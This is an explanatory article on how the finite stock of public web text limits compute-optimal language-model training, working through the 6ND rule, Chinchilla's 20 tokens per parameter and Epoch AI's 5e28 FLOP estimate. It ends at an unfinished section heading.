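# The training compute ceiling implied by the stock of public text

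## What a data-limited compute ceiling is

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn by predicting text that people wrote, and the supply of public text is finite. Developers usually increase the amount of training text in step with the size of the model, so the supply limits how large a training run can be while remaining efficient. Estimates of the supply, adjusted for quality and repeated use in training, come to a few hundred trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). That would be enough for an efficient training run of roughly 5e28 arithmetic operations (a 5 followed by 28 zeros).

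*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates the stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. More text also calls for a larger model, so ten times the text allows about a hundred times the compute. The two ends of the interval therefore differ by a factor of about a hundred in compute, not counting uncertainty about how large a model should be for a given amount of text.

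### Tokens, parameters, loss and FLOP

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a model processes it. One token averages about 0.8 English words, or 4 bytes of plain text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, since revised) explain that tokens are a better unit than words or bytes because some languages have no spaces between words, computer code has no clear words, and file size depends on compression. Token counts still depend on the tokenizer, since common ones produce 0.2 to 0.5 tokens per byte.

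The model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, whose values are set during training. The model's size, N, is its number of parameters. Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model central to this subject, has 70 billion parameters.

During training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program compares those probabilities with the token that did. The loss is the model's average error, so lower is better. The error for each token is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If that probability was one quarter, the loss on that token is 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. The average never reaches zero, because nobody can predict every next word of a text, however well they know the language.

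Developers can also train a model on the same text more than once. Each full pass is an epoch. If the unique stock U is the number of distinct usable tokens, then R epochs over it give D = RU training tokens, so four epochs over 1 trillion tokens give 4 trillion. The model learns less from the fourth pass than from the first, so those 4 trillion tokens improve it less than 4 trillion fresh tokens would. The effective stock is the amount of fresh text that would improve the model as much as repeated training on the usable text.

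A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Training compute, C, is the total number of FLOP in a training run, not the number per second. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026) estimated 1.8e19 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-1 of 2018 and nearly 1e27 for its GPT-6 Astra of 2026. The GPT-6 Astra estimate is about a fiftieth of 5e28 FLOP.

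### Six operations per parameter per token

Training a model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of text, so the size of the model and the amount of text determine the training compute (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*).

Two of the six FLOP come from the forward pass, in which the model turns the text so far into a prediction. Nearly all of this work is multiplying inputs by parameters and adding up the products, so each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition.

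The other four belong to the backward pass. Here the training program works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little, a quantity called the gradient, and it goes through the model's layers from last to first. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a language model for computer code, gives the reason why this costs about twice as much as the forward pass: every layer needs gradients with respect to its parameters and also with respect to its inputs. The parameter gradients tell the program how to adjust that layer. The input gradients go back to the preceding layer, which produced those inputs and needs the information for its own adjustment. Each set costs another multiplication and addition per parameter. Over a whole run this gives

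C ≈ 6ND

so that Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, took about 5.9e23 FLOP.

The rule leaves out part of the attention mechanism, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. The compute for that part grows with the length of the passage, but in practice the omission is small. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations in full for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 1% below and 10% above the rule's. For Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, compared 3.8e25 FLOP by the rule with 4.06e25 by a detailed count, a gap of about 6%. They add that training mainly on passages of more than 100,000 tokens would need a finer formula, and that N should count only the active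 parameters in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. None of this matters much for the ceiling, because its other inputs are uncertain by factors of several.

### Why a larger model needs more text

The 6 FLOP rule gives the total compute for a training run, but not how to divide it between parameters and tokens. A developer could use the same compute to train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot of text.

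Hoffmann and colleagues studied the choice by training more than 400 models. They described the loss as a sum of three parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The term with N is the error from having too few parameters, and the term with D is the error from training on too little text. A larger model shrinks only the parameter term. With their fitted values (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the formula gives a loss of 2.58 for a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. Ten times as many parameters on the same text lower the loss to 2.39, and an infinitely large model would still have a loss of 2.23. The model of 10 billion parameters reaches a lower loss than that, 2.13, when it is trained on 200 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier found the same general pattern, with diminishing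 returns when either model size or the amount of text stays fixed while the other grows.

The compute-optimal split of a fixed training compute budget is the division between model size and tokens that gives the lowest loss. By the 6 FLOP rule, a budget of 1e21 FLOP is enough to train a model of 4.74 billion parameters on about 35 billion tokens, or one of 2.80 billion parameters on about 60 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained both, and the smaller model performed better. But a model can also be too small for its budget. At each of nine fixed budgets from 6e18 to 3e21 FLOP, they found that loss fell as model size increased, reached a minimum, and then rose because the larger models had too few tokens to train on.

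DeepMind tested this at scale by training Chinchilla with about the same compute it had used for Gopher, a model four times as large trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against 60.0% for Gopher. DeepMind acknowledged in the paper that these were the only two comparable runs at that size, so the evidence for the exact position of the optimum comes mostly from much smaller models.

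A finite stock of text creates a compute ceiling because the optimal number of training tokens grows with the compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at a ratio now usually quoted as about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows algebraically that the ratio stays nearly constant because the two error terms shrink at similar rates. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had instead recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times the tokens. On that advice, a finite stock of text would have constrained developers far less.

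"Optimal" here means the lowest loss for a given training budget, ignoring the cost of using the model afterwards. A developer who expects many users may prefer a smaller model that is cheaper to run, and train it on extra text to make up for its size. Training on more tokens per parameter than the compute-optimal number is called overtraining, and training on fewer is called undertraining. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for instance, was overtrained, with roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

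### The ceiling and what it does not limit

The data-limited ceiling is the training compute at which a compute-optimal run would use the whole effective stock. Below it, a developer with more compute can increase both the model size and the amount of training text. A run can exceed the ceiling, but the extra compute has to go into a larger model trained on the same text, or into epochs beyond those already included in the effective stock, and it lowers the loss less than it would with fresh text.

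The ceiling applies to each training run separately, because training on text doesn't use it up, and the whole stock remains available for the next model. "Running out" of text means only that the next run cannot have more text than the last one had.

Estimating when developers will run out of public text also requires a forecast of compute, which the ceiling itself does not depend on. Villalobos and colleagues give an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032, based on their stock estimate and two projections of dataset size, one that extends past growth and another that starts from expected compute budgets. Suppose that a developer's largest run uses a fiftieth of the ceiling. If its runs grow fivefold a year, the pace that Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models since 2020, it will reach the ceiling in about two and a half years. If they only double each year, it will take more than five and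 a half years.

The ceiling depends on the stock of text, not on the chips, electricity and time available for training. An H100, a widely used Nvidia training chip, has a peak speed of about 1e15 FLOP per second, and language model training typically achieves 20% to 60% of that peak, according to Erben and colleagues. At 40%, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 40 years to perform 5e28 FLOP. A larger cluster with faster chips would cut that time but would not increase the stock of text. Epoch AI points out that longer training runs have supplied about a third of scaling progress since 2018, and that an end to this trend could slow the growth of compute after 2027. Developers may well reach a limit of this kind before they reach the limit of text.

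The ceiling is also not a limit on capability, since the same compute can produce more or less capable models. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) paired model designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. At a budget of 1e19 FLOP, better datasets accounted for a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. The runs were tiny and the tests fairly easy, so the multipliers may not hold at the frontier, but the results show that the quality of text matters as well as its quantity. Stricter filtering lowers the ceiling because it leaves fewer tokens, yet the model trained on them may be more capable.

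Developers can also improve a model without drawing on public text. Erben and colleagues observe that the link between pre-training compute (the compute used in the initial phase of training on text) and capability has weakened as developers use more computation while the model is answering, generate training text with other models and let models learn from self-play. Villalobos and colleagues expect innovations to keep progress going after the text runs out.

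### The four inputs

The ceiling depends on four quantities. Villalobos and colleagues used the values below, and each is open to dispute.

- Raw stock is the number of tokens of public text that exist. For the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, they estimate 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
- Usable share is the fraction worth training on once filters have removed poor text. They take it to be between 10% and 40% of web text without duplicates.
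- Repetition is the gain from reading the same text over several epochs, which they cap at a factor of five.
- Tokens per parameter is the compute-optimal ratio, about 20.

The effective stock is the product of raw stock, usable share and repetition, so a higher value for any of them raises the ceiling. A higher number of tokens per parameter lowers the ceiling, because it reduces the size of the largest model that the stock can train.

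## How a number of tokens becomes a number of FLOP

A developer who knows the effective stock of text and the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter can work out the ceiling in a few lines. The starting point is the 6 FLOP rule:

C = 6ND

Let t stand for the number of tokens per parameter. A compute-optimal run then satisfies

D = tN

so the right model size for D tokens is N = D/t. Putting D/t in place of N in the 6 FLOP rule leaves an expression with only the tokens and the ratio:

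C = 6 × (D/t) × D = 6D²/t

At 20 tokens per parameter, 6/t is 0.3, and the formula becomes

C = 0.3D²

Setting D to the effective stock gives the ceiling. For hand calculation, it is easier to count D in trillions of tokens, square it, and multiply by 3e23. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens give 1.96 × 3e23, or 5.9e23 FLOP, as before.

The constant 0.3 is no more exact than the 20 from which it is derived. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the 20 as calibrated against real compute-optimal runs, because it does not follow cleanly from the coefficients Hoffmann and colleagues fitted.

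### Why the tokens are squared

Doubling the text quadruples the compute needed for compute-optimal training. The model has twice as many tokens to process, and each token takes twice as much compute because the compute-optimal model is twice as large. With 100 trillion tokens, the model has 5 trillion parameters, so each token takes 6 × 5 trillion, or 3e13 FLOP, and the total is 3e27 FLOP. With 200 trillion tokens, the model has 10 trillion parameters, so each token takes 6e13 FLOP and the total is 1.2e28 FLOP. A developer who doubled the text but kept the model at 5 trillion parameters would only double the compute, and the model would be overtrained, at 40 tokens per parameter.

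The table applies the formula to a range of stocks, at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Training tokens | Parameters | FLOP per token | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 5 trillion | 3e13 | 3e27 |
| 300 trillion | 15 trillion | 9e13 | 2.7e28 |
| 400 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2e14 | 4.8e28 |
| 500 trillion | 25 trillion | 1.5e14 | 7.5e28 |
| 1,000 trillion | 50 trillion | 3e14 | 3e29 |

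The top and bottom rows are the ends of the 90% interval from Villalobos and colleagues. Epoch AI's later forecast, *AI in 2030*, has the same range, so the implied ceilings still run from 3e27 to 3e29 FLOP.

The ceiling grows with the square of the stock, so an estimate of the stock that is 10% too high makes the ceiling 21% too high. The same relationship applies when a developer adds other data to the text. In a 2024 report on whether training runs can keep growing until 2030, Epoch AI estimated that images, video and audio could plausibly triple the available data, which would allow runs about ten times as large.

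Doubling the ratio t only halves the ceiling, whereas doubling the amount of text quadruples it, but people use very different values of t. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay about the future growth of training compute, suggests 240 tokens per active parameter for a very sparse mixture-of-experts model. At that ratio, 400 trillion tokens are enough for only 4e27 FLOP, a twelfth of the figure in the table, and a run of 5e28 FLOP would need about 1,400 trillion tokens. Overtraining also raises t and so lowers the ceiling, which Villalobos and colleagues put at about 6e27 FLOP for models overtrained by a factor of five.

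The exponent of 2 is itself an approximation, because it assumes that the best ratio is the same at every scale. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* derives the general rule, in which the optimal ratio is proportional to

C^((α − β)/(α + β))

where α and β are the exponents in the loss formula. The ratio stays constant only if they are equal. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in three ways how the optimal number of tokens grows with compute, and found powers of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54. A power of 0.50 gives the square. With 0.54, compute grows as D to the power 1.85, and ten times the text allows about 71 times the compute instead of 100. The earlier results of Kaplan and colleagues correspond to a power of 0.27, at which ten times the text would allow about 5,000 times the compute.

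Hoffmann and colleagues also published a projection close to the ceiling. For a model of 10 trillion parameters, they list 216.2 trillion tokens and 1.30e28 FLOP. The short formula gives 1.40e28 FLOP for the same number of tokens, about 8% more, because it assumes 20 tokens per parameter and their projection has 21.6. Their projection is an extrapolation too, since the largest models in their experiments had about 16 billion parameters. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)*, another online essay, points out that 5e28 FLOP is seven orders of magnitude beyond the largest of those experiments, which used 3e21 FLOP.

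### From compute back to tokens

Solving the formula for D gives the amount of text that a compute-optimal run of a given size needs:

D = √(tC/6)

Villalobos and colleagues used this version, with t = 20, to turn a forecast of training compute into a forecast of dataset sizes. They also used it to check a gap in their data. The developers of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra had not disclosed how much text they used, but Epoch AI had estimated the models' training compute at around 5e25 FLOP. Multiplying by 20/6 gives 1.67e26, and the square root is 1.29e13, or about 13 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 650 billion parameters.

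The largest datasets disclosed at the time were similar in size: DBRX was trained on 12 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that the undisclosed datasets were probably of the same order of magnitude. This is reasonable, but it does not confirm the formula, because nobody outside the companies knew the actual ratio of tokens to parameters. Llama 3 70B used about 214 tokens per parameter, and a run of 5e25 FLOP at that ratio would need 42 trillion tokens.

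If an estimate of a model's compute is wrong by a factor of ten, the number of tokens calculated from it is wrong by a factor of only about 3.2, so a rough estimate of compute can give a fairly good estimate of the dataset's size. Errors grow when compute is calculated from tokens, so a rough estimate of the stock gives a poor estimate of the ceiling.

### Where the figure of 5e28 comes from

Villalobos and colleagues projected the effective stock and the size of the largest training datasets for each year. The median projections meet in 2028, at around 400 trillion tokens. The paper gives about 5e28 FLOP, the familiar ceiling, as the matching compute for models that are not overtrained, and the formula gives 4.8e28 FLOP.

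Villalobos and colleagues' headline estimate of the stock, however, is 300 trillion tokens. On the web page that accompanies the paper, they give this estimate and then write that there is enough data for a compute-optimal run of 5e28 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens give only 2.7e28 FLOP, so the second figure does not follow from the first. Using 5e28 FLOP on 300 trillion tokens would require a model of about 28 trillion parameters, with fewer than 11 tokens for each.

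Most of the difference comes from the growth of the web. Epoch AI estimates that public text grows by about 7% a year, which would turn 300 trillion tokens in 2024 into 393 trillion in 2028.

In episode 37 of the podcast AXRP (2024), the host, Daniel Filan, summarized the paper's results with the same two numbers, roughly 300 trillion tokens and 5e28 FLOP. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI and a co-author of the paper, agreed that this sounded about right. But when Sevilla worked through the calculation, he started from 400 trillion tokens. He divided by 20 to get 20 trillion parameters, then multiplied 6 by the tokens and the parameters to get 4.8e28, which he rounded to 5e28.

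The ceiling of 5e28 FLOP assumes a stock of 400 trillion tokens, so it applies to a particular year, and the two figures should be quoted together. If the stock grows by 7% a year, the ceiling grows by about 14%, because it is proportional to the square of the stock. Starting from 300 trillion tokens in 2024, the ceiling would be 3.5e28 FLOP in 2026 and 8e28 in 2032, the two ends of the period in which Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to use up the stock. Their interval for the growth rate runs from 0% to 10% a year, so even this gradual rise is uncertain.

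### The text-only figure of 8e28

In its report on growth until 2030, Epoch AI reached a somewhat higher ceiling for text alone, 8e28 FLOP. It used an estimate of 500 trillion tokens for the indexed web after removing duplicates, about 30 times the size of the largest datasets known at the time, which had about 15 trillion tokens. A compute-optimal model trained on 30 times the data would also have 30 times the parameters, so training it would take 900 times the compute.

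This argument squares the increase in tokens, as the formula does, but it gives a multiple, so it needs a starting point. A compute-optimal run on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.75e25 FLOP, and 900 times that is 6.1e28. Epoch AI's figure is 8e28, and the difference comes from rounding. The multiple of 900 is the square of 30, but the ratio of 500 to 15 is about 33.3, and its square, 1,111, gives 7.5e28. Epoch AI calculates the same number directly in a note, using 25 trillion parameters and 500 trillion tokens, and rounds it up to 8e28.

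This works only if the starting run is compute-optimal. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8e25 FLOP, which by the 6 FLOP rule means roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter. Multiplying its compute by 900 gives only 3.4e28 FLOP, because the larger run would keep the ratio of 39 tokens per parameter.

Developers have since disclosed larger datasets. *Slowdown After 2028* cites 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. 500 trillion tokens is only 12.5 times as much text as 40 trillion, which allows about 156 times the compute. The ceiling is still 7.5e28 FLOP, because a compute-optimal run on 40 trillion tokens already takes 4.8e26 FLOP.

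The two published ceilings differ only because they are based on different stocks of text. Both use 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of the stock. Epoch AI's 500 trillion tokens are 1.25 times the 400 trillion in the paper, which makes its ceiling about 1.6 times as high.

Epoch AI expected the stock to grow by about 50% by the end of the decade, but left this growth out of the 8e28 figure and considered it too small to discuss in detail. Growth to 750 trillion tokens would more than double the ceiling, to 1.7e29 FLOP. Epoch AI's final range of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP does account for growth, but it covers images, video and audio as well as text.

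### Errors of units

The formula requires a count of tokens, but writers often switch between tokens and words. Epoch AI's report gives the size of the indexed web as about 500 trillion words in its summary but 500 trillion tokens in its body. The body is almost certainly right, since Villalobos and colleagues estimate 510 trillion tokens for the same part of the web. At 0.8 words per token, 500 trillion words would be 625 trillion tokens, which would raise the ceiling from 7.5e28 to 1.2e29 FLOP, a factor of about 1.6.

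Converting words to tokens in the wrong direction causes a larger error. A token is shorter than a word on average, so the number of tokens is the number of words divided by 0.8. Multiplying by 0.8 instead would turn 500 trillion words into 400 trillion tokens and give 4.8e28 FLOP, which is too low by a factor of 2.4. The result would also look convincing because it is close to the familiar 5e28.

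Villalobos and colleagues made this mistake in an appendix on private messages, where they convert an average WhatsApp message of 5.66 words into about 4.5 tokens instead of about 7.1. Correcting it would raise their estimate for Meta's messaging apps from 165 trillion tokens a year to about 260 trillion. It would not change the ceiling, because private messages are not part of the public stock.

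Readers can also mistake bytes for tokens, since estimates of the size of the web often start from file sizes. At 4 bytes per token, this mistake would overstate the ceiling by a factor of 16.

### Counting repetition twice

Miscounting epochs can cause a larger error than any of these. An effective stock already includes the gain from repetition, so multiplying it by a number of epochs counts that gain twice. Villalobos and colleagues' figure of 300 trillion tokens is an effective stock, and multiplying it by five epochs would give 1,500 trillion tokens and a ceiling of 6.8e29 FLOP, which is 25 times too high.

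The 500 trillion tokens in Epoch AI's calculation are easy to mistake for a plain count of text on the web. Epoch AI explains in a note that it multiplied the stock by five for repeated epochs and divided it by five for poor-quality text. These adjustments cancel in the median estimate, so the raw and effective stocks are both 500 trillion tokens. A reader who multiplied by five again for epochs would get 1.9e30 FLOP, which is 25 times too high, and one who divided by five again for quality would get 3e27 FLOP, which is 25 times too low.

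Multiplying by epochs is correct when the starting number is a stock of unique, usable text. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* assumes 100 trillion tokens of text worth keeping, trained on 20 times, for 2,000 trillion training tokens. With a guess of 100 tokens per parameter, the formula gives 6 × (2e15)²/100, or 2.4e29 FLOP. The essay later raises the ratio to 150, partly because repeated text seems to require more tokens per parameter, which lowers the result to 1.6e29 FLOP.

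These figures are not directly comparable with 5e28, even apart from the different ratio. The 2,000 trillion tokens include 20 passes over the same 100 trillion, and repeated text is worth less than the same amount of fresh text. Villalobos and colleagues allow at most a fivefold gain from repetition, which would turn the 100 trillion tokens into an effective stock of 500 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ceiling would then be 7.5e28 FLOP.

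The 6 FLOP rule applies to the number of tokens processed, since a repeated token takes as much compute as a new one. Using the effective stock for D is a simplification that works well for a few epochs, when repeated text is still nearly as useful for training as new text. At 20 epochs, the effective stock is much smaller than the number of tokens processed, so a calculation has to keep the two separate.

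## Estimating the stock of usable public text

Villalobos and colleagues estimate the text on the indexed web by multiplying three numbers:

tokens = web pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte

Google's index contains an estimated 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token corresponds to about 4 bytes. The index therefore contains roughly 440 trillion tokens (250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4).

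The paper's published median is higher, at 510 trillion tokens, because it comes from a simulation, which gave each input a probability distribution, drew values at random many times, and took the median of the results. The paper does not explain the 70 trillion gap, but lopsided intervals probably account for it. For example, the interval for token size runs from 2 to 5 bytes around a central value of 4. A log-normal distribution, the kind used in the simulation, has a median of about 3.2 bytes if 95% of it lies between 2 and 5. Dividing by 3.2 instead of 4 gives about 550 trillion tokens.

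### Counting pages with word frequencies

The number of pages is the hardest of the three inputs to measure. Villalobos and colleagues inferred it from search results, using a method van den Bosch and colleagues published in 2016. They measured how often words occur in RefinedWeb, a large sample of cleaned web pages, then looked up how many results Google reports for those words. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in the sample, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should have about 250 billion pages.

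A single word gives a poor estimate of the number of pages, so the calculation used 100 words, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale of frequency from common to rare. The median of the 100 estimates was 250 billion pages and the mean was 330 billion. The estimates varied widely between words, as the interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion shows.

The method relies on Google's result counts, which differ by source. Villalobos and colleagues took them from Google's programming interface, which gives counts about twice as high as the ordinary search page for the same words. Van den Bosch and colleagues used the search page and found an index of tens of billions of pages. Halving the page count would halve the stock and cut the ceiling to a quarter. Villalobos and colleagues also cite a higher figure, from a 2024 article by C. Shepard whose title gives Google's index as 400 billion documents.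 At 7,000 bytes each, that would be 700 trillion tokens.

The method also assumes that words are about as common in the sample as in the index. Changes in vocabulary over time hardly matter, since word frequencies from different years between 2013 and 2021 gave estimates within 10% of each other. The mix of languages could matter more. About 45% of pages in Common Crawl, the open web archive behind RefinedWeb, are in English, but one survey put the English share of web content at only 20%. If the survey is right, the true stock could be 2.25 times the estimate. Villalobos and colleagues consider this too small to change their conclusions, which mainly concern dates, but it would raise the compute ceiling by a factor of about five.

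Applied to earlier years, the same method suggests that Google's index has not grown over the past decade, even though the number of internet users has. Studies find that 2% to 16% of links break each year, so old pages may be disappearing about as fast as new ones appear. Google may also keep its index at a fixed size to limit costs, or the method may miss growth outside Western countries. If the stock of text isn't growing either, it will still be 300 trillion tokens in 2028 rather than 400 trillion, and the ceiling will be 2.7e28 FLOP rather than 5e28.

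The length of a page is less uncertain. In Common Crawl, the average page had about 6,100 bytes of plain text in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021. The complete files are 10 to 20 times larger because they include layout code and scripts.

### Which text is public

Villalobos and colleagues also estimate two other stocks, one smaller than the indexed web and one larger. The smaller is Common Crawl, at 130 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 100 trillion to 260 trillion. Its more than 250 billion page captures cover only 75 billion distinct addresses. At 7,000 bytes per address and 4 bytes per token, those addresses hold about 131 trillion tokens, in line with the published figure.

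Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the larger stock, the whole web, contains 3,100 trillion tokens, with an interval from 1,900 trillion to 5,200 trillion. They first used statistics from large platforms to estimate that people uploaded 180 trillion to 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They then scaled this amount by the number of internet users in each earlier year and added up the yearly amounts.

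Common Crawl and the indexed web are public in the sense that a program can read their pages without an account. The whole web also includes closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram, so its size is only an upper bound on the stock of public text.

Estimates of the amount of text on the closed web are very rough. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on four platforms and divided each amount by the platform's share of web traffic. This gives a total of 3,000 trillion tokens for the closed web based on Facebook's 100 trillion, but only 140 trillion based on Reddit, an open platform they included as a check. They settled on an average of 760 trillion. Private messages would add more than 1,000 trillion.

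The estimate of the usable stock excludes private text and social media posts. Training on private text would violate users' privacy and probably bring lawsuits, and social media posts are probably of lower quality than web pages. The text is also divided among competing companies, so no single training run is likely to get all of it. A company could still train on text from its own platform, but even Facebook's text amounts to only a fifth of the indexed web before any filtering.

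### The quality cut

Much of the indexed web is advertising, boilerplate and other text that does little to improve a model. An estimated 10% to 40% of the indexed web (a 95% interval) is usable, meaning that developers can keep that share without a significant loss of performance. Villalobos and colleagues call one dataset better than another if it produces a better model at a similar size, so developers discover a dataset's quality by training models on it.

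The estimate of how much public text is usable relies on two experiments from 2023. Penedo and colleagues filtered and deduplicated Common Crawl to make RefinedWeb, a dataset of 5 trillion tokens. Models trained on it outperformed models trained on curated collections. The filtering step removed about 30% of the text. Marion and colleagues started with a part of Common Crawl that ordinary filters had already reduced to 20% of its original size. They scored the remaining text by perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts it, and tried removing different amounts. The best model came from removing half, which left 10% of the original text. Adding the other half back seemed to bring no benefit over repeating the 10% they had kept.

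The range of 10% to 40% is a judgment informed by these two experiments, neither of which measured it. Penedo's filter kept about 70% of the text and Marion's final step kept 50%, both above the range. The lower bound of 10% is a share of the raw crawl, but Villalobos and colleagues apply it to text without duplicates. Some strictness is reasonable because they counted pages by address, and the same article can appear at many addresses. Their 510 trillion tokens therefore probably include a good deal of duplicate text.

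The cut reduces the 510 trillion tokens to between about 50 trillion and 200 trillion unique usable tokens, not counting any gain from repeating data. The table gives the compute ceiling for a single pass over each stock, at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Stock | Tokens | Single-pass ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, unfiltered | 130 trillion | 5.1e27 |
| Common Crawl, 10% to 40% kept | 13 to 52 trillion | 5.1e25 to 8.1e26 |
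| Indexed web, unfiltered | 510 trillion | 7.8e28 |
| Indexed web, 10% to 40% kept | 51 to 204 trillion | 7.8e26 to 1.2e28 |
| Whole web, unfiltered and partly private | 3,100 trillion | 2.9e30 |

Reaching the familiar ceiling of 5e28 FLOP would take about 400 trillion tokens, twice as many as remain after the loosest quality filter, so it depends on training on the same text several times. The ranges in the table reflect only the quality filter, and uncertainty about the number of pages would widen them.

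New evidence about quality can greatly change the estimate. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that there were only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, assuming that good training data was roughly half web text and half books, papers and similar sources. After Penedo and colleagues showed that well-filtered web text could outperform such sources, Villalobos and colleagues raised their estimate fivefold, which raises the compute ceiling by a factor of 25.

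Ideas can still repeat in a dataset after duplicate text is removed. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* argued that twenty differently worded explanations of the Schrödinger equation teach a model little more about it than ten do, so a very large dataset may contain far fewer useful tokens than its size suggests. Someone replied that ordinary training text has always had this redundancy, so the scaling laws already include its effect. That answers the objection as long as new text resembles the old. Another commenter noted that the laws assume text from a fixed source, while developers have presumably used the best text first. If so, the last 100 trillion tokens of the web may be worth less than the first.

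### Checking the estimate against later datasets

The best check on the Common Crawl figure is the DCLM pool, a public dataset that researchers use to compare filtering methods. It has 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, and *Slowdown After 2028* gives the same number for the unfiltered archive before 2023. This is nearly twice the median estimate of Villalobos and colleagues, though still inside their interval. Because the pool is unfiltered, it probably counts some pages more than once. It confirms that Common Crawl has on the order of 100 trillion tokens of text or more, but it cannot confirm that the indexed web has four times as much. Epoch AI's later forecast to 2030 is not an independent check, because it comes from the same organization as the original estimate.

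Developers' training sets provide another comparison. The largest disclosed set is still Meta's for Llama 4 Scout (April 2025), with about 40 trillion tokens, according to the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, an online table that quotes developers' figures. The largest for 2026 is Meituan's for LongCat-2.0 (June), with more than 35 trillion, according to XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*. DeepSeek states more than 32 trillion for its V4 models, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 33 trillion for the larger one. Smaller sets remain common. For example, *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion for a model released in August.

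| Model | Released | Training tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | about 40 trillion | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | about 22 trillion | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| Qwen 3 | May 2025 | 36 trillion | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | The Decoder |
| LongCat-2.0 | June 2026 | more than 35 trillion | XYZ Labs |
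| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 trillion | *Motif 3* |

These sizes are all below the estimate of 50 trillion to 200 trillion usable tokens, so they are consistent with it. If the largest sets, at 36 trillion to 40 trillion tokens, came entirely from Common Crawl, they would be 15% to 17% of the DCLM pool, which is also within the quality range. Essential-Web, an open dataset, has 24 trillion tokens, or a tenth of the pool (Import AI, 2025).

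The comparison is weakened because a training set can contain much besides unique public text. OLMo 2 32B, for instance, trained on 6 trillion tokens, which were 1.5 epochs of about 4 trillion unique tokens. DeepSeek combines public text with data licensed from other companies. Developers also add text that models have written or reworked. In the dataset released with *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, web and question-answering text makes up only 5.3 of about 21.6 terabytes. Most of the rest is worked solutions in mathematics and code, rewritten text, and examples of reasoning and planning.

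Outsiders usually can't tell how much of a training set is public human writing. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 open-weight model releases. Of these, 37 disclosed the size of the training data, but only three met the standard for describing its subject areas and two for its languages. Documentation has not steadily improved, either. DeepSeek's models fell from 6 to 3 on the paper's 24-point scale over successive releases.

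The largest disclosed training sets did not grow between April 2025 and June 2026. A shortage of good text could explain this, but so could limited compute, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic may have larger undisclosed sets. The disclosed sizes therefore don't establish how much usable public text exists.

Text written by AI makes the stock of human writing harder to measure. Villalobos and colleagues exclude it from their estimate based on internet users, but a count of web pages cannot separate it from human writing. They cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models alone were producing 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. Much of that output goes to private conversations, but some reaches the web. DeepSeek removed automatically generated and templated pages from its web data, according to The Decoder. As such pages become more common, the web may grow without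 adding to the supply of human text.

### How stable a token is

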